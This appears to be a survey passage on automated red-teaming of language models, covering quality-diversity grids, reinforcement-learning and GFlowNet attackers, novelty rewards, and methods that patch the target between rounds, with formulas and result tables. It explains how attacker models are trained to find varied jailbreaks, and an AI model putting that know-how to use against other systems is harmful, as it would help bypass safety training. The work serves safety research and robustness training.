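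In *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) use a grid to train attacker models. They start with several copies of GPT-2 (2019), which is very small by current standards, and assign each copy some of the attack styles. They periodically reassign the styles, giving each attacker the ones it produces most often. Each cell of the grid stores many prompts for further training. Once a cell is full, a new prompt replaces the least harmful one there if the new prompt is more harmful.

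The reward multiplies three probabilities: that the answer is unsafe, that it belongs to the requested risk category, and that the prompt has the requested style. An attack that scores 0.9 for harm, 0.8 for category and 0.1 for style gets a reward of 0.072, while one that scores 0.6, 0.8 and 0.8 gets 0.384. An attacker therefore gets little reward for repeating the same kind of attack under a different label. Rainbow Teaming allows this repetition because it doesn't check its labels.

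The table shows the share of cells each training method filled, with the archive's total harm score in brackets. GFlowNets is the method Lee and colleagues used to train an attacker to produce prompts in proportion to their reward.

| Training method | Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | Gemma-2-9B (2024) | Qwen2.5-7B (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 58% (64.4) | 60% (68.9) | 66% (80.3) |
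| GFlowNets | 81% (89.0) | 75% (73.4) | 79% (97.3) |
| Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming | 97% (101.3) | 99% (95.2) | 97% (129.6) |

On Llama-3.1-8B, the new method filled 20% more cells than GFlowNets but raised the total score by only 14%, so its average attack was slightly less harmful. The higher total came from filling more of the grid, which is what Wang and colleagues wanted. But the test favours their method, because it was the only method rewarded for filling these cells. The main experiments generate attacks but don't train a target model on them.

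### Changing the grid

Work from 2026 mostly changes what the cells contain or how the search defines them. *T-MAP* (2026) keeps the grid of risk categories and attack styles but applies it to AI agents that use tools. Its judge looks at the agent's whole sequence of actions, since the harm may lie in what the agent does rather than in what it writes. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) evolves attack strategies instead of the text of prompts, and labels each cell by strategy and encoding. This lets a developer see which strategies worked, but it limits the search to a smaller range of possible attacks.

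Other researchers group prompts into "species" to preserve variety, as separate species do in nature. *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation* (2026) argues for explicit groups to keep the search from settling on a single type of attack. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) drops the grid and groups prompts by the similarity of their text, so it can include kinds of attack that nobody listed in advance. But similar wording is only a rough guide to similar tactics, so one tactic worded two ways could end up as two species.

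None of these changes deals with the 39% success rate on the retrained model. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) points out that Rainbow Teaming, RainbowPlus and Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming all improve the attacks while the target stays the same. Samvelyan and colleagues expected that alternating between search and training would make the model more robust with each round, but they tested only one round.

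## Attacker models trained by reinforcement learning

Rainbow Teaming keeps its successes in a grid and leaves the attacker model's weights alone. Reinforcement learning changes the weights instead.

### From a verdict to a change in weights

A language model writes a prompt one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of the whole prompt is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In each round of training, the attacker writes a batch of prompts, and the judge's score for each answer is the reward. The size of each update depends on the gap between a prompt's score and the batch average. If four prompts score 0, 0, 0.2 and 1, the average is 0.3, so the update makes the last prompt more likely, with a weight of +0.7, and the others less likely, with weights of −0.3, −0.3 and −0.1.

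The attacker uses the same weights to generate every prompt, so an update based on one prompt also changes the probability of prompts it hasn't written yet. If a bedtime story gets the target to reveal the number 7, the attacker also becomes more likely to write a bedtime story about the number 8. REINFORCE is the simplest algorithm of this kind, and PPO adds a limit on how much each update can change the model.

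### Why the attacker repeats itself

Training of this kind maximises the expected reward, the sum over all prompts of π(*x*) × *r*(*x*), where π(*x*) is the probability that the attacker writes prompt *x* and *r*(*x*) is its reward. Suppose one prompt earns 0.9 and another 0.8. Moving 1% of the probability from the second to the first raises the expected reward by 0.001, and so does moving the next 1%. The best attacker by this standard therefore writes only the top-scoring prompt. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that better exploration wouldn't change this optimum, even if the training tried every possible prompt.

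Many jailbreak prompts may tie for the top score. The expected reward is then the same however the attacker divides its attempts among them, but training still favours whichever prompt it started with.

Suppose an attacker can write only three prompts. A and B always succeed and earn a reward of 1, while C always fails and earns 0. Their starting probabilities are 20%, 10% and 70%. Each prompt has an adjustable score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. On average, each training step changes a prompt's score in proportion to its probability times the difference between its reward and the mean reward, which starts at 0.3. This product is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 for A but only 0.07 for B, because the attacker writes A twice as often. With small steps, by the time 99% of attempts succeed, A has a probability of about 92.5% and B about 6.5%. A is then about 14 times as likely as B, up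 from twice as likely at the start, although B works just as well.

The usual safeguard is a penalty for straying from the starting model. It subtracts β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the attacker's probabilities have moved. Korbak and colleagues show that the optimum is then

π*(*x*) = π₀(*x*) · exp(*r*(*x*)/β) / *Z*

where π₀ is the starting model and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Since A and B have the same reward, they keep their original ratio of 2 to 1 for any β above zero. In theory, then, even a tiny penalty should prevent the collapse.

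In practice it doesn't, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers an explanation. A real model usually can't reproduce the ideal distribution exactly, so training produces an approximation, and a small β favours the approximations that succeed most often. Suppose one attacker samples from the most promising 5% of what the starting model would write, which gives a KL divergence of ln(1/0.05) ≈ 3, and succeeds 95% of the time. Another always writes a single prompt that the starting model would produce once in 1,100 tries, which gives a divergence of about 7, and always succeeds. The varied attacker scores 0.95 − 3β and the repetitive one 1 − 7β, so the repetitive one scores higher whenever β is below 0.0125.

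Raising β can weaken the attacker, because one that stays close to an ordinary language model is usually bad at attacking. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, tried several values of β and found none that made the attacks both successful and varied. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes the attacker's word choices more random, increased variety but not by enough.

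### Novelty rewards

Hong and colleagues' remedy is to pay the attacker for writing something new. Their full reward for a prompt *x* that draws the answer *y* is

*R*(*y*) − β · KL − λ_E · log π(*x*) + λ₁ · *B*_SelfBLEU(*x*) + λ₂ · *B*_Cos(*x*)

The third term is an entropy bonus, which gives a higher reward for prompts the attacker was unlikely to write. The last two terms compare the prompt with everything the attacker has written during training, one by shared word sequences and the other by similarity of meaning. A successful prompt therefore gets a smaller novelty reward each time the attacker repeats it. The entropy bonus alone did not increase variety in wording, so comparison with past prompts seems to matter more than randomness.

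With GPT-2 (2019, 137 million parameters) as the attacker and Dolly-v2-7B (2023) as the target, the method found more toxic answers and a wider variety of prompts than ordinary reinforcement learning did. An earlier paper, *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023), reports that without a reward for variety within each batch, its attacker produced only a very narrow set of prompts, some of them just a few words repeated over and over.

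Hong and colleagues also found 196 prompts that drew answers from Llama-2-7b-chat (2023) that their classifier labeled toxic. The four they print in the main text are innocent questions, and the answers are strange rather than toxic. In one, the model insists that college football isn't a real activity. The classifier's toxicity probabilities for these answers ranged from 51% to 94%. Rewarding novelty along with the classifier's score can evidently produce a varied set of prompts whose answers are wrongly classified as toxic.

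*DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) identifies another weakness. The reward for new meanings averages a prompt's similarity over the whole history, so it hardly reacts to repetition once the history is long. Suppose the attacker has written 999 prompts and then writes an unusual one whose average similarity to them is 0.1. If it writes the same prompt again, the average rises only to (999 × 0.1 + 1)/1,000 ≈ 0.101. Even with 100 copies in the history, it is about 0.18. *DiveR-CT* instead compares each prompt with its 16 nearest neighbours, so the similarity reaches 1 once the history contains 16 copies.

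DiveR-CT also trains the attacker to keep the judge's average score above a set threshold instead of maximising it. A weight adjusts automatically to keep the average there, so the rest of the reward can favour variety. Against a version of GPT-2 tuned to follow instructions, ordinary reinforcement learning, Hong and colleagues' method and DiveR-CT all succeeded 87% to 89% of the time. The average cosine distance between successful prompts was 0.031 for ordinary reinforcement learning, 0.360 for Hong and colleagues' method and 0.378 for DiveR-CT. DiveR-CT scored about 45% higher than Hong and colleagues' method on the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of different items in a set. Most of that advantage seems to come from the threshold. At a success rate of about 69%, DiveR-CT's Vendi score was 0.123 when new prompts were compared with their nearest neighbours among earlier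 prompts and 0.117 when they were compared with the whole history, while Hong and colleagues' method scored 0.084.

Novelty rewards also need retuning for each target. If successes are rare, an attacker can earn more reward by writing new but harmless prompts than by looking for attacks that work. In tests by Lee and colleagues (2024), PPO with novelty rewards found no successful attacks on Gemma-2b-it or Llama-2-7b-chat.

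### Sampling in proportion to reward

Lee and colleagues replace the training objective. Their GFlowNet (generative flow network) learns to write prompts in proportion to their reward, so if three prompts have rewards of 4, 4 and 2, it should write them 40%, 40% and 20% of the time. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes dividing each reward by the output's current probability to get the same result.

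For Lee and colleagues, the reward of a prompt is the product of two parts:

*R*(*x*) = exp(*t*(*x*)/β) · *p*_ref(*x*)^(1/γ)

Here *t*(*x*) is the average logarithm of the judge's toxicity score over several answers, and *p*_ref(*x*) is the probability that an ordinary language model would write the prompt. The *p*_ref(*x*) term discourages gibberish. The settings β and γ control how sharply the reward favours toxic answers and natural wording.

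The attacker learns by minimising the trajectory balance loss:

*L*(*x*) = (log *Z* + log π(*x*) − log *R*(*x*))²

If the loss is zero for every prompt, then π(*x*) = *R*(*x*)/*Z*, which is the distribution the researchers want. The normalising constant *Z* is the sum of the rewards over all possible prompts. Nobody can compute this sum, so the researchers treat *Z* as another parameter to learn during training.

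In the example with rewards of 4, 4 and 2, *Z* is 10. Suppose the attacker currently writes the three prompts 70%, 20% and 10% of the time. Before squaring, the loss is log(10 × 0.7/4) ≈ 0.56 for the first prompt and log 0.5 ≈ −0.69 for each of the others. Training therefore makes the first prompt less likely and the other two more likely. Ordinary reinforcement learning would make the first prompt even more likely, because its reward is above average.

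With a bad estimate of *Z*, this correction fails. If the current estimate is 2, the three values become −1.05, −2.30 and −2.30. All three are negative, so training raises the probability of whichever prompt the attacker samples, and 70% of the time that is the prompt it already overuses.

Trajectory balance can also learn from prompts that earlier versions of the attacker wrote, which gives it a practical advantage over PPO. Lee and colleagues draw about half of their training prompts from a store of past attempts, so successful prompts that the attacker no longer writes can still influence its training.

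### Retraining on the stored successes

The balance between toxicity and natural wording was hard to get right. In an example from Lee and colleagues, three grammatical prompts had nearly equal toxicity scores, but the ordinary language model gave the two longer ones log-probabilities of about −83 and −88 and the short one about −26. If γ is 1, that difference alone makes the short prompt's reward more than 10²⁴ times that of either longer one. An attacker that samples strictly in proportion to this reward would essentially never write the longer prompts.

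Their second stage avoids the problem. During the first stage, they save every prompt that passes one threshold for toxicity and another for natural wording. They then discard the trained attacker, return to the original model and train it to imitate the saved prompts, giving each the same weight regardless of its scores. Against Llama-2-7b-chat, the first stage took almost 42 hours and the second about two.

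The second stage raised the success rate per prompt on Gemma-2b-it from 11.6% to 85.2%. The table also shows how often prompts from attackers trained on Gemma-2b-it worked on four of the ten other models tested (all from 2023 or 2024).

| Attacker | Gemma-2b-it | Llama-2-7b | Llama-3-70b | Gemma-7b | Mistral-7b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with examples | 18.3% | 8.1% | 20.3% | 24.9% | 25.5% |
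| REINFORCE | 98.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90.8% |
| PPO with novelty rewards | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GFlowNet, first stage | 11.6% | 5.2% | 13.2% | 14.7% | 43.6% |
| GFlowNet, both stages | 85.2% | 27.4% | 52.0% | 67.8% | 66.6% |

REINFORCE had the highest success rate on its own target and scored zero on nine of the ten others. It generated nearly the same prompt every time, so its result on another model depends on whether that one prompt works there. The figures are averages over five training runs, so the zeros may come from as few as five distinct prompts. They are weak evidence about how well REINFORCE's prompts would transfer if it found more of them.

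An attacker trained only on examples of harmful prompts did better than the first-stage GFlowNet on every model except Mistral-7b, including Gemma-2b-it. Much of the benefit of feedback in this experiment came from saving the prompts that had worked and training on all of them equally.

### Comparing prompts in pairs

Kwon and colleagues' Stable-GFlowNet (May 2026) removes *Z* from the loss by comparing two prompts at a time:

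*L*(*y*₁, *y*₂) = [log(π(*y*₁)/π(*y*₂)) − log(*R*(*y*₁)/*R*(*y*₂))]²

If one prompt has twice the reward of another, the attacker should write it twice as often, and checking this doesn't require summing over all prompts. If two prompts have equal reward but the attacker writes them with probabilities of 70% and 20%, the loss is (log 3.5)² ≈ 1.57, and training moves the two probabilities closer together.

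To show that this leads to the same distribution, let *f*(*y*) = log π(*y*) − log *R*(*y*), so the loss is (*f*(*y*₁) − *f*(*y*₂))². For two independent draws, the expected squared difference is twice the variance of *f*. It is zero only if *f* is the same constant *C* for every prompt the attacker can write, which means that π(*y*) = *e*^*C* · *R*(*y*). Since probabilities sum to 1, *e*^*C* must equal 1/*Z*. The proof assumes that every prompt has a positive reward and a nonzero chance of being written.

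That assumption holds for language models, but it doesn't guarantee that training will reach the optimum. Suppose two prompts have equal rewards and the attacker writes the second only once in a million tries. The expected loss is only about 0.0004, because a pair that would reveal the imbalance almost never comes up. A collapsed attacker can therefore have a tiny loss. Stored prompts also help with this problem. Kwon and colleagues take four of the 12 prompts in each batch from a store that excludes close copies.

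*Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2025) had already replaced the learned *Z* with an estimate from each batch. Its system also splits the work across GPUs, so that some generate attacks while another trains the attacker. With four to eight times as many GPUs, it ran about seven times faster than Lee and colleagues' first stage. When GPT-2 attacked GPT-2, the average distance between prompts fell from 0.65 to 0.42 on four GPUs. When Llama 3.2 1B attacked Llama 3.1 8B (both 2024), it rose slightly, from 0.32 to 0.35. Dropping the learned *Z* evidently doesn't guarantee more variety, although other parts of the system also changed.

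Comparing prompts in pairs and comparing each prompt with the batch average give the same update up to a constant factor, because the average squared difference between all pairs in a batch is exactly twice the variance around the batch mean. Kwon and colleagues tested both and counted 108 unique attacks for pairs and 106 for the average, compared with 67 for a learned *Z*. The success rates were 82.9% for pairs and 91.4% for the average. Since the two losses are equivalent, that gap is probably mostly due to chance, and smaller differences between versions of the method may be too.

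### Filtering noise and gibberish

Comparing pairs lets Kwon and colleagues ignore small differences in reward, which may be noise. The target's answers vary, so the same prompt can score 0.6 on one occasion and 0.8 on the next, and a pairwise loss combines the noise from two prompts. The researchers drop any pair whose log rewards differ by less than a threshold, which they set at 0.5 in the main runs. At that setting, one reward has to be about 1.65 times the other for the pair to count.

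Training therefore never directly compares two prompts of equal reward, but a third prompt with a different reward can link them. With rewards of 4, 4 and 2, the method skips the pair of 4s and compares each 4 with the 2. The first two prompts should each be twice as likely as the third, so they should be equally likely. Kwon and colleagues prove that the optimum stays the same as long as a chain of usable pairs connects all the prompts. Adding the filter raised the number of unique attacks from 108 to 121 and the success rate from 82.9% to 92.2%.

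The second filter penalizes gibberish. Kwon and colleagues average the log-probabilities of the seven least likely tokens in each prompt under an ordinary language model, and reduce the reward to almost nothing if the average is too low. A prompt that passes keeps its full reward, so the attacker gains nothing by using even more ordinary wording. They compared this filter with other ways of keeping prompts readable, and the table gives the number of unique attacks for each.

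| Fluency control | Learned *Z* | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Multiply reward by the prompt's probability | 14 | 20 |
| Cut-off on the whole prompt's log-probability | 65 | 78 |
| Cut-off on the least likely tokens | 67 | 108 |

The choice of fluency control affected the number of unique attacks more than the choice of loss did. With the older loss, replacing the multiplication with a cut-off on the least likely tokens raised the number from 14 to 67. Keeping the multiplication but switching to the loss on pairs raised it only to 20.

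### Attack results

The table adds two methods to the results from Kwon and colleagues mentioned earlier. In those tests, Qwen2.5-1.5B attacked Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct (both 2024) with 1,024 prompts per method.

| Attacker | Success rate per prompt | Unique attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted with examples, no feedback | 2.5% | 21 |
| PPO | 91.7% | 3 |
| PPO with novelty rewards | 36.8% | 4 |
| GFlowNet | 93.8% | 18 |
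| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 134 |

The standard GFlowNet produced many more unique attacks than PPO, but its attacks were still very repetitive, with about 960 successful ones falling into 18 clusters. Kwon and colleagues describe this baseline as trajectory balance with a store of past prompts and don't mention Lee and colleagues' second stage. If they didn't use that stage, the result probably understates what the full method can do.

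The table also leaves out the attempts made during training. Kwon and colleagues' settings imply about 25,600 newly written prompts over a run of 400 updates, before the 1,024 in the test. With the same number of attempts, the attacker prompted with examples would have had about 650 successes at its rate of 2.5%. Nobody has reported how many clusters those would form, but there might well be more than 134. After training, the trained attacker has the advantage, since it can keep producing successes at 37 times the prompted attacker's rate.

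Stable-GFlowNet's lead in variety also shrinks on models it hasn't trained against. When Kwon and colleagues tried the same attackers on gpt-oss-20b (2025), about 51% of Stable-GFlowNet's prompts succeeded, compared with about 9% of the example-based attacker's. But Stable-GFlowNet found 90 unique attacks and the example-based attacker found 78, a difference well within the variation between runs. On Qwen3-4B (2025), though, Stable-GFlowNet found 37 and the example-based attacker found 4.

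### What counts as a unique attack

These counts depend on how similar two prompts can be and still count as different attacks. Greedy clustering usually goes through the prompts in order and starts a new cluster whenever a prompt isn't similar enough to any existing one. Suppose A and B have a similarity of 0.72, B and C also 0.72, and A and C only 0.55. With a threshold of 0.7, starting from B gives one cluster and starting from A gives two. A threshold of 0.75 gives three. Kwon and colleagues used 0.7, and found that the counts for the two GFlowNet methods kept rising as they raised the threshold, while the counts for most other methods levelled off early.

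The choice of clustering method can also change the ranking. In one run, greedy clustering sorted Stable-GFlowNet's 976 successes into 107 clusters, the standard GFlowNet's 962 into 15, and the 29 from the attacker prompted with examples into 23. HDBSCAN, which looks for dense groups of similar prompts, found 81, 18 and 3 clusters, respectively. Stable-GFlowNet came first under both methods, but the attacker prompted with examples beat the standard GFlowNet only under greedy clustering.

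The average distance between prompts was 0.72 for the example-based attacker and only 0.48 for Stable-GFlowNet. A typical pair of Stable-GFlowNet's attacks is more alike, but it has so many more successful attacks that they cover more clusters in total.

Changing the judge had only a modest effect on the trained attackers. Kwon and colleagues trained with Llama Guard 3 as the judge, then rescored the attacks with another classifier, ShieldGemma-9B (2024). Stable-GFlowNet's success rate stayed at about 93%, while its unique attacks fell from 134 to 107. Rainbow Teaming's reported success rate fell from 66.1% to 2.3%, but the first figure is doubtful because elsewhere the paper reports only 38 successes in 1,024 prompts, or 3.7%, which would make the drop much smaller.

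Even when two judges agree that the answers are harmful, the attacks may all exploit the same weakness. The paper prints six of Stable-GFlowNet's successful prompts. All six ask for a slogan, name or title, usually a humorous one, for something illegal or disreputable. An embedding model may put them in separate clusters because their subjects differ, even though they all use the same tactic.

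## Active Attacks: patching the target while the search runs

Most of the methods so far leave the target unchanged during the search, so an attack that succeeds once keeps earning reward. *Active Attacks* removes that reward by stopping the search at regular intervals, training the target to refuse the attacks found so far, and sending a new attacker against the patched target.

### The algorithm

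The method adds a few steps to the training of a GFlowNet attacker:

1. The attacker trains against the target for 1,000 steps. Every prompt that the judge, Llama Guard 2, scores as harmful enough goes into a permanent store.
2. The target receives each stored prompt with an instruction to refuse it, and the researchers fine-tune the target on the refusals it writes.
3. The researchers replace the trained attacker with a fresh copy of the original. They also empty its buffer, the temporary record of prompts and rewards that it learns from.
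4. The fresh attacker starts searching the patched target.

A full run takes 5,000 steps and produces five attackers and four patches. The researchers then train one last attacker to imitate the successful prompts from all five. For the final safety training, they use attacks from every round instead of relying on the target they patched along the way, because the order of the patches might have skewed it.

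### Why a success sends the attacker elsewhere

A GFlowNet attacker should write each prompt with a frequency proportional to its reward. For equally natural prompts, the reward is proportional to e^(*r*/0.1), where *r* is the judge's estimate that the answer is harmful. Suppose a bedtime story that reveals the number 7 has an *r* of 0.9, and an equally natural prompt asking for a table has an *r* of 0.5. The attacker should write the story e^4 ≈ 55 times as often as the table. If a patch lowers the story's *r* to 0.05, the attacker should then write the table e^4.5 ≈ 90 times as often as the story.

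The patch usually affects similar stories too, so the attacker loses a whole group of prompts. In Adaptive Instruction Composition, by contrast, a success raises the predicted value of similar combinations. Novelty rewards also discourage repetition, but they measure it by the prompt's text. With a patched target, a reworded story that still works earns its full reward.

Emptying the buffer matters because its rewards come from the unpatched target, where the story still scores 0.9. Replacing the attacker means the next round doesn't start with a habit of writing stories. However, five fresh starts might produce some variety even without the patches. The experiments don't include an attacker that restarts five times against an unchanged target, so we can't tell how much the patches and the restarts each contribute.

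With Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct (2024) as the target, patching added only 1 hour and 18 minutes, or 5.76%, to the 22 hours and 34 minutes spent training the attackers. Diversity rose with each round until it levelled off after five. The target may still have had weaknesses that the search missed, because the attacker was a 1.5-billion-parameter model and the test prompts were at most 20 tokens long. Most of the attacks are questions too short for the elaborate disguises in WildJailbreak.

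### Varied wording, one kind of harm

Active Attacks found that prompts can look varied by embedding distance and still be about the same kind of harm. In the paper's examples, six prompts from an ordinary GFlowNet attacker all ask how to find out where someone lives or is staying. Six from PPO with novelty rewards all concern access to computer networks or their vulnerabilities. The Active Attacks method found successful prompts in six of Llama Guard 2's 11 hazard categories.

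They therefore propose a measure called categorical distance. Llama Guard 2 assigns each prompt to one of the 11 hazard categories or labels it non-toxic. Two prompts have a distance of 0 if they share a label and 1 if they don't, and the score is the average distance over all pairs. For a large set, this is 1 − Σ*p*ᵢ², where *p*ᵢ is the share of prompts with label *i*. The score is 0 if every prompt is about privacy, and about 0.83 if the prompts are spread evenly over six categories.

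This measure has limitations too. It records an attack's subject but not its tactic, so one fictional frame applied to six subjects scores 0.83, while six tactics applied to one subject score 0. Failed attacks can also raise the score, because "non-toxic" counts as a label. For example, a set that is half privacy attacks and half harmless prompts scores 0.5.

The judge's labels can also be wrong. One of the six examples from Active Attacks asks for the standard treatment for tetanus, which the judge classifies as specialised advice. The target's answer, an antitoxin, is ordinary medical information. An attacker that moves on whenever the target learns to refuse will explore prompts that the judge mislabels as well as prompts that expose the target's weaknesses.

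### Training the attacker and target in turn

An earlier method, *MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), also updates both the attacker and the target. It starts with two copies of the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA (2023), one for each role, and about 1,700 handwritten attack prompts. In each round, the researchers give the attacker a prompt that worked in the previous round, and it writes a similar one. If the new prompt also works, they train the attacker to produce it from the old one. The successful prompts and the new weights of both models carry over to the next round.

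In Ge and colleagues' method, the target trains on those of its own answers that one reward model rates safe and another rates helpful. An attack that draws only harmful answers helps train the attacker but gives the target nothing to learn from, so the target learns mostly from attacks it can already handle. Ge and colleagues partly addressed this by adding a safety instruction in the first round and sampling several answers per prompt in the last. Active Attacks avoids the problem by training the target to refuse.

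The table shows the share of answers that MART's safety reward model rated unsafe.

| Prompts | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out handwritten attacks | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Anthropic's harmlessness test | 26.7% | 15.1% | 10.0% | 7.3% | 6.9% |
| The attacker's new prompts | – | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |

The 84.7% fall on the handwritten attacks was measured with the same reward model that had chosen the training data. Human raters found a smaller fall, from 17.2% to 8.0%. Ge and colleagues stopped after four rounds because only about 10% of new attacks were working, too few to provide enough training data. They suggest bringing in other attack methods or human testers at that point.

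*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) replaced MART's separate rounds with continuous training. In Self-RedTeam, its method, a single model plays both attacker and target, and each update changes both. The attacker rewrites direct requests from WildJailbreak, half of them harmful and half benign. It wins if the target answers a harmful request or refuses a benign one. The method keeps no store of attacks, so only the model's weights carry over from one step to the next.

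They prove that if training reached a Nash equilibrium, where neither role could do better by changing its strategy alone, the target would answer every prompt safely according to the judge. If some prompt still drew an unsafe answer, the attacker could send it every time and always win. The target would then do better by refusing everything, so this would not be an equilibrium. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will reach an equilibrium, and the judge may wrongly label some answers as safe.

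Sharing weights can cause the safety training to spread to the attacker role, so that the model refuses to write attacks. This happened in fewer than 10% of saved versions of a Llama 3.1 model.

In TriPlay-RL, Tan and colleagues train an attacker, a target and a judge in turn, each a separate model. A pool of past successful prompts serves only to lower the attacker's reward for new prompts that resemble them. The target trains on prompts from the newest attacker. The judge trains on the accumulated attacks and answers, which several other models label by vote. Updating the judge doesn't always make it reliable. On a test with three possible labels, the 14-billion-parameter judge reached 98.2% accuracy, but the 4-billion-parameter one only rose from 48.2% to 56.2%.

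ReSI, a method from Zheng and colleagues, changes the training procedure as well as the models. In each round, three methods attack the current target using requests from WildJailbreak's training set. An automated research agent based on GPT-4o (2024) then tries different ways of training on the successful attacks, first in small pilots and then at full scale. The best version becomes the next round's target if it is safer than the current one and passes helpfulness tests. Training can also include examples from earlier rounds.

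### Does a changing target keep attacks varied?

Liu, Jiang and colleagues trained a second attacker against a fixed target and compared its attacks with those from self-play. GPT-4o sorted about 250 attacks from each attacker by main tactic, using WildTeaming's list of 35 tactics. Against the fixed target, 86.3% of attacks used the same tactic, placing the request in a detailed context. In self-play, the most common tactic accounted for 29.8% of attacks.

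They also calculated an effective number of tactics, 2^*H*, where *H* is the entropy of the distribution in bits. If an attacker used four tactics equally often, *H* would be 2 and the effective number 4. The effective number was 4.6 for self-play and 1.9 for the fixed target. So the changing target helped considerably, but 4.6 is still small compared with the 35 tactics on the list, all of which random composition can use without any training.

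Tan and colleagues separated the effect of changing the target from the effect of penalizing resemblance to past successes. The table gives a diversity score, which combines wording overlap and embedding similarity, and attack success rates against two other models.

| Target and judge keep training | Similarity penalty | Diversity | Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B (2025) | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (2024) |
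|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.588 | 85.4% | 6.6% |
| Yes | No | 0.514 | 90.9% | 6.0% |
| No | Yes | 0.156 | 95.1% | 2.8% |
| No | No | 0.004 | 98.2% | 0.2% |

Training the target during the search preserved far more variety in the attacks than the penalty did. The attacker with neither lost almost all variety. It had the highest success rate on the weaker model but hardly ever succeeded against the stronger one. When the experiment stops training the target, it also stops training the judge, so some of the difference may come from the attacker having learned to exploit the judge.

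*GPT-Red* (2026) describes the same pattern in a larger self-play run. The attacker's success rate dips whenever the targets learn to resist a strategy, and the attacker then moves on to new strategies.

### Comparisons with a fixed dataset

Varied attacks are useful for safety training only if they make the target more robust than more easily obtained data would. Liu, Jiang and colleagues tested this by training some targets with self-play and others on fixed prompts, using the same reinforcement learning algorithm for both. The table gives attack success rates on WildJailbreak's disguised requests and on DAN templates. Both groups of targets also trained on ordinary helpful answers to protect their conversational ability.

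| Target (2024) | WildJailbreak, before | WildJailbreak, fixed prompts | WildJailbreak, self-play | DAN, fixed prompts | DAN, self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.6% | 65.5% | 53.9% | 32.8% | 33.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4% | 56.6% | 48.9% | 21.4% | 22.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5% | 25.9% | 21.4% | 23.0% | 23.9% |

Self-play did better on WildJailbreak in every comparison, by 4.5 to 13.3 percentage points, but it had no advantage on DAN templates. When the helpful answers were left out of training, self-play also did better on DAN for the three Qwen models, though not for Llama. Without those answers, both self-play and fixed-prompt training scored much worse on conversation.

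The comparison is less favourable to self-play than it looks, because the fixed prompts were WildJailbreak's direct requests, and the researchers kept its disguised requests for testing. In the WildTeaming experiments, even 60,000 direct requests did little to help a model resist disguised ones, so a target trained on them is a weak baseline. The result shows that adding attacks during training helps, but not that attacks written by an adapting opponent work better than the same number composed at random beforehand. To test that, the researchers could train the same models on WildJailbreak's disguised requests, then attack both these and the self-play models with methods that neither group had seen.

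Self-play also takes longer, by 44% to 48% without the helpful answers, mostly because it adds 50% more training examples.

Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ARES*, compare adaptive and random choices more directly. They build each attack from a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic. After a warm-up in which every component is equally likely, each success raises the weights of the components used. The new weight is

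*w*′ = min(*w* · (1 + 0.2 · *s*_judge/5 + 0.2 · min(*s*_rm/40, 1)), 0.15)

where *s*_judge is the harm score from 0 to 5, and *s*_rm is the score from the reward model that will later train the target. If both are at their maximum, the weight grows by 40%. Ignoring the rescaling after each update, a component that starts at 0.05 reaches the cap of 0.15 after four such successes. The method also raises the weight of the component's category, so that related components get more attempts. With a coefficient of 0.3 instead of 0.2, the search risked collapsing onto a few components.

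ARES thus composes prompts randomly, gradually favouring what works. The target stays fixed during the search, and the repairs come afterwards. Liang and colleagues first repair the reward model, because it sometimes gives harmful answers high scores and would otherwise teach the target to produce more of them. They then use the repaired reward model to train the target, Qwen3-1.7B (2025), on the prompts that had jailbroken it.

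Their baselines include a target given the same two repairs with a fixed safety dataset. They also compared adaptive weights with uniform ones and concluded that adapting the weights accounts for most of the improvement and matters more than the exact coefficient. These results are evidence for outcome-informed search, but they come from one very small target and a limited list of components. They don't show whether the advantage would hold against thousands of mined tactics.

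MART, TriPlay-RL and ReSI help less with this question. Ge and colleagues compared MART with an attacker whose weights never changed. That attacker produced fewer successes and improved the target less, but it also saw only a few examples. Tan and colleagues report that with TriPlay-RL, attack success against Qwen3-14B (2025) on JailbreakBench fell from 31.5% to 4.6%, but they did not compare this with a target trained on fixed data. Zheng and colleagues take their requests from WildJailbreak but compare ReSI with two other training methods, not with training on WildJailbreak's own attacks.

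### Forgetting earlier attacks

When a target trains on new attacks, it may lose its resistance to old ones. For example, if the second round contains only attacks that use tables, the target might start complying with bedtime-story attacks again. Active Attacks guards against this by including all the attacks found so far in each patch. ReSI can mix in earlier safety examples. MART trains the target only on the current round's prompts, and TriPlay-RL uses only the newest attacker.

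The most direct test of forgetting would be to save the attacks from the first round and try them again on the final target. The nearest evidence is from fixed tests. MART's unsafe answers fell in every round on both of its fixed test sets, which suggests little forgetting over four rounds. TriPlay-RL's targets improved overall, but their results fluctuated between rounds, which could reflect forgetting or just noise. ReSI was not trained on HarmBench, and attack success rates against its targets there fell or stayed the same. The rate for DeepSeek-V4-Flash went from 33.25% to 2.00%, and the rate for Safin-1 stayed at 0.25%.

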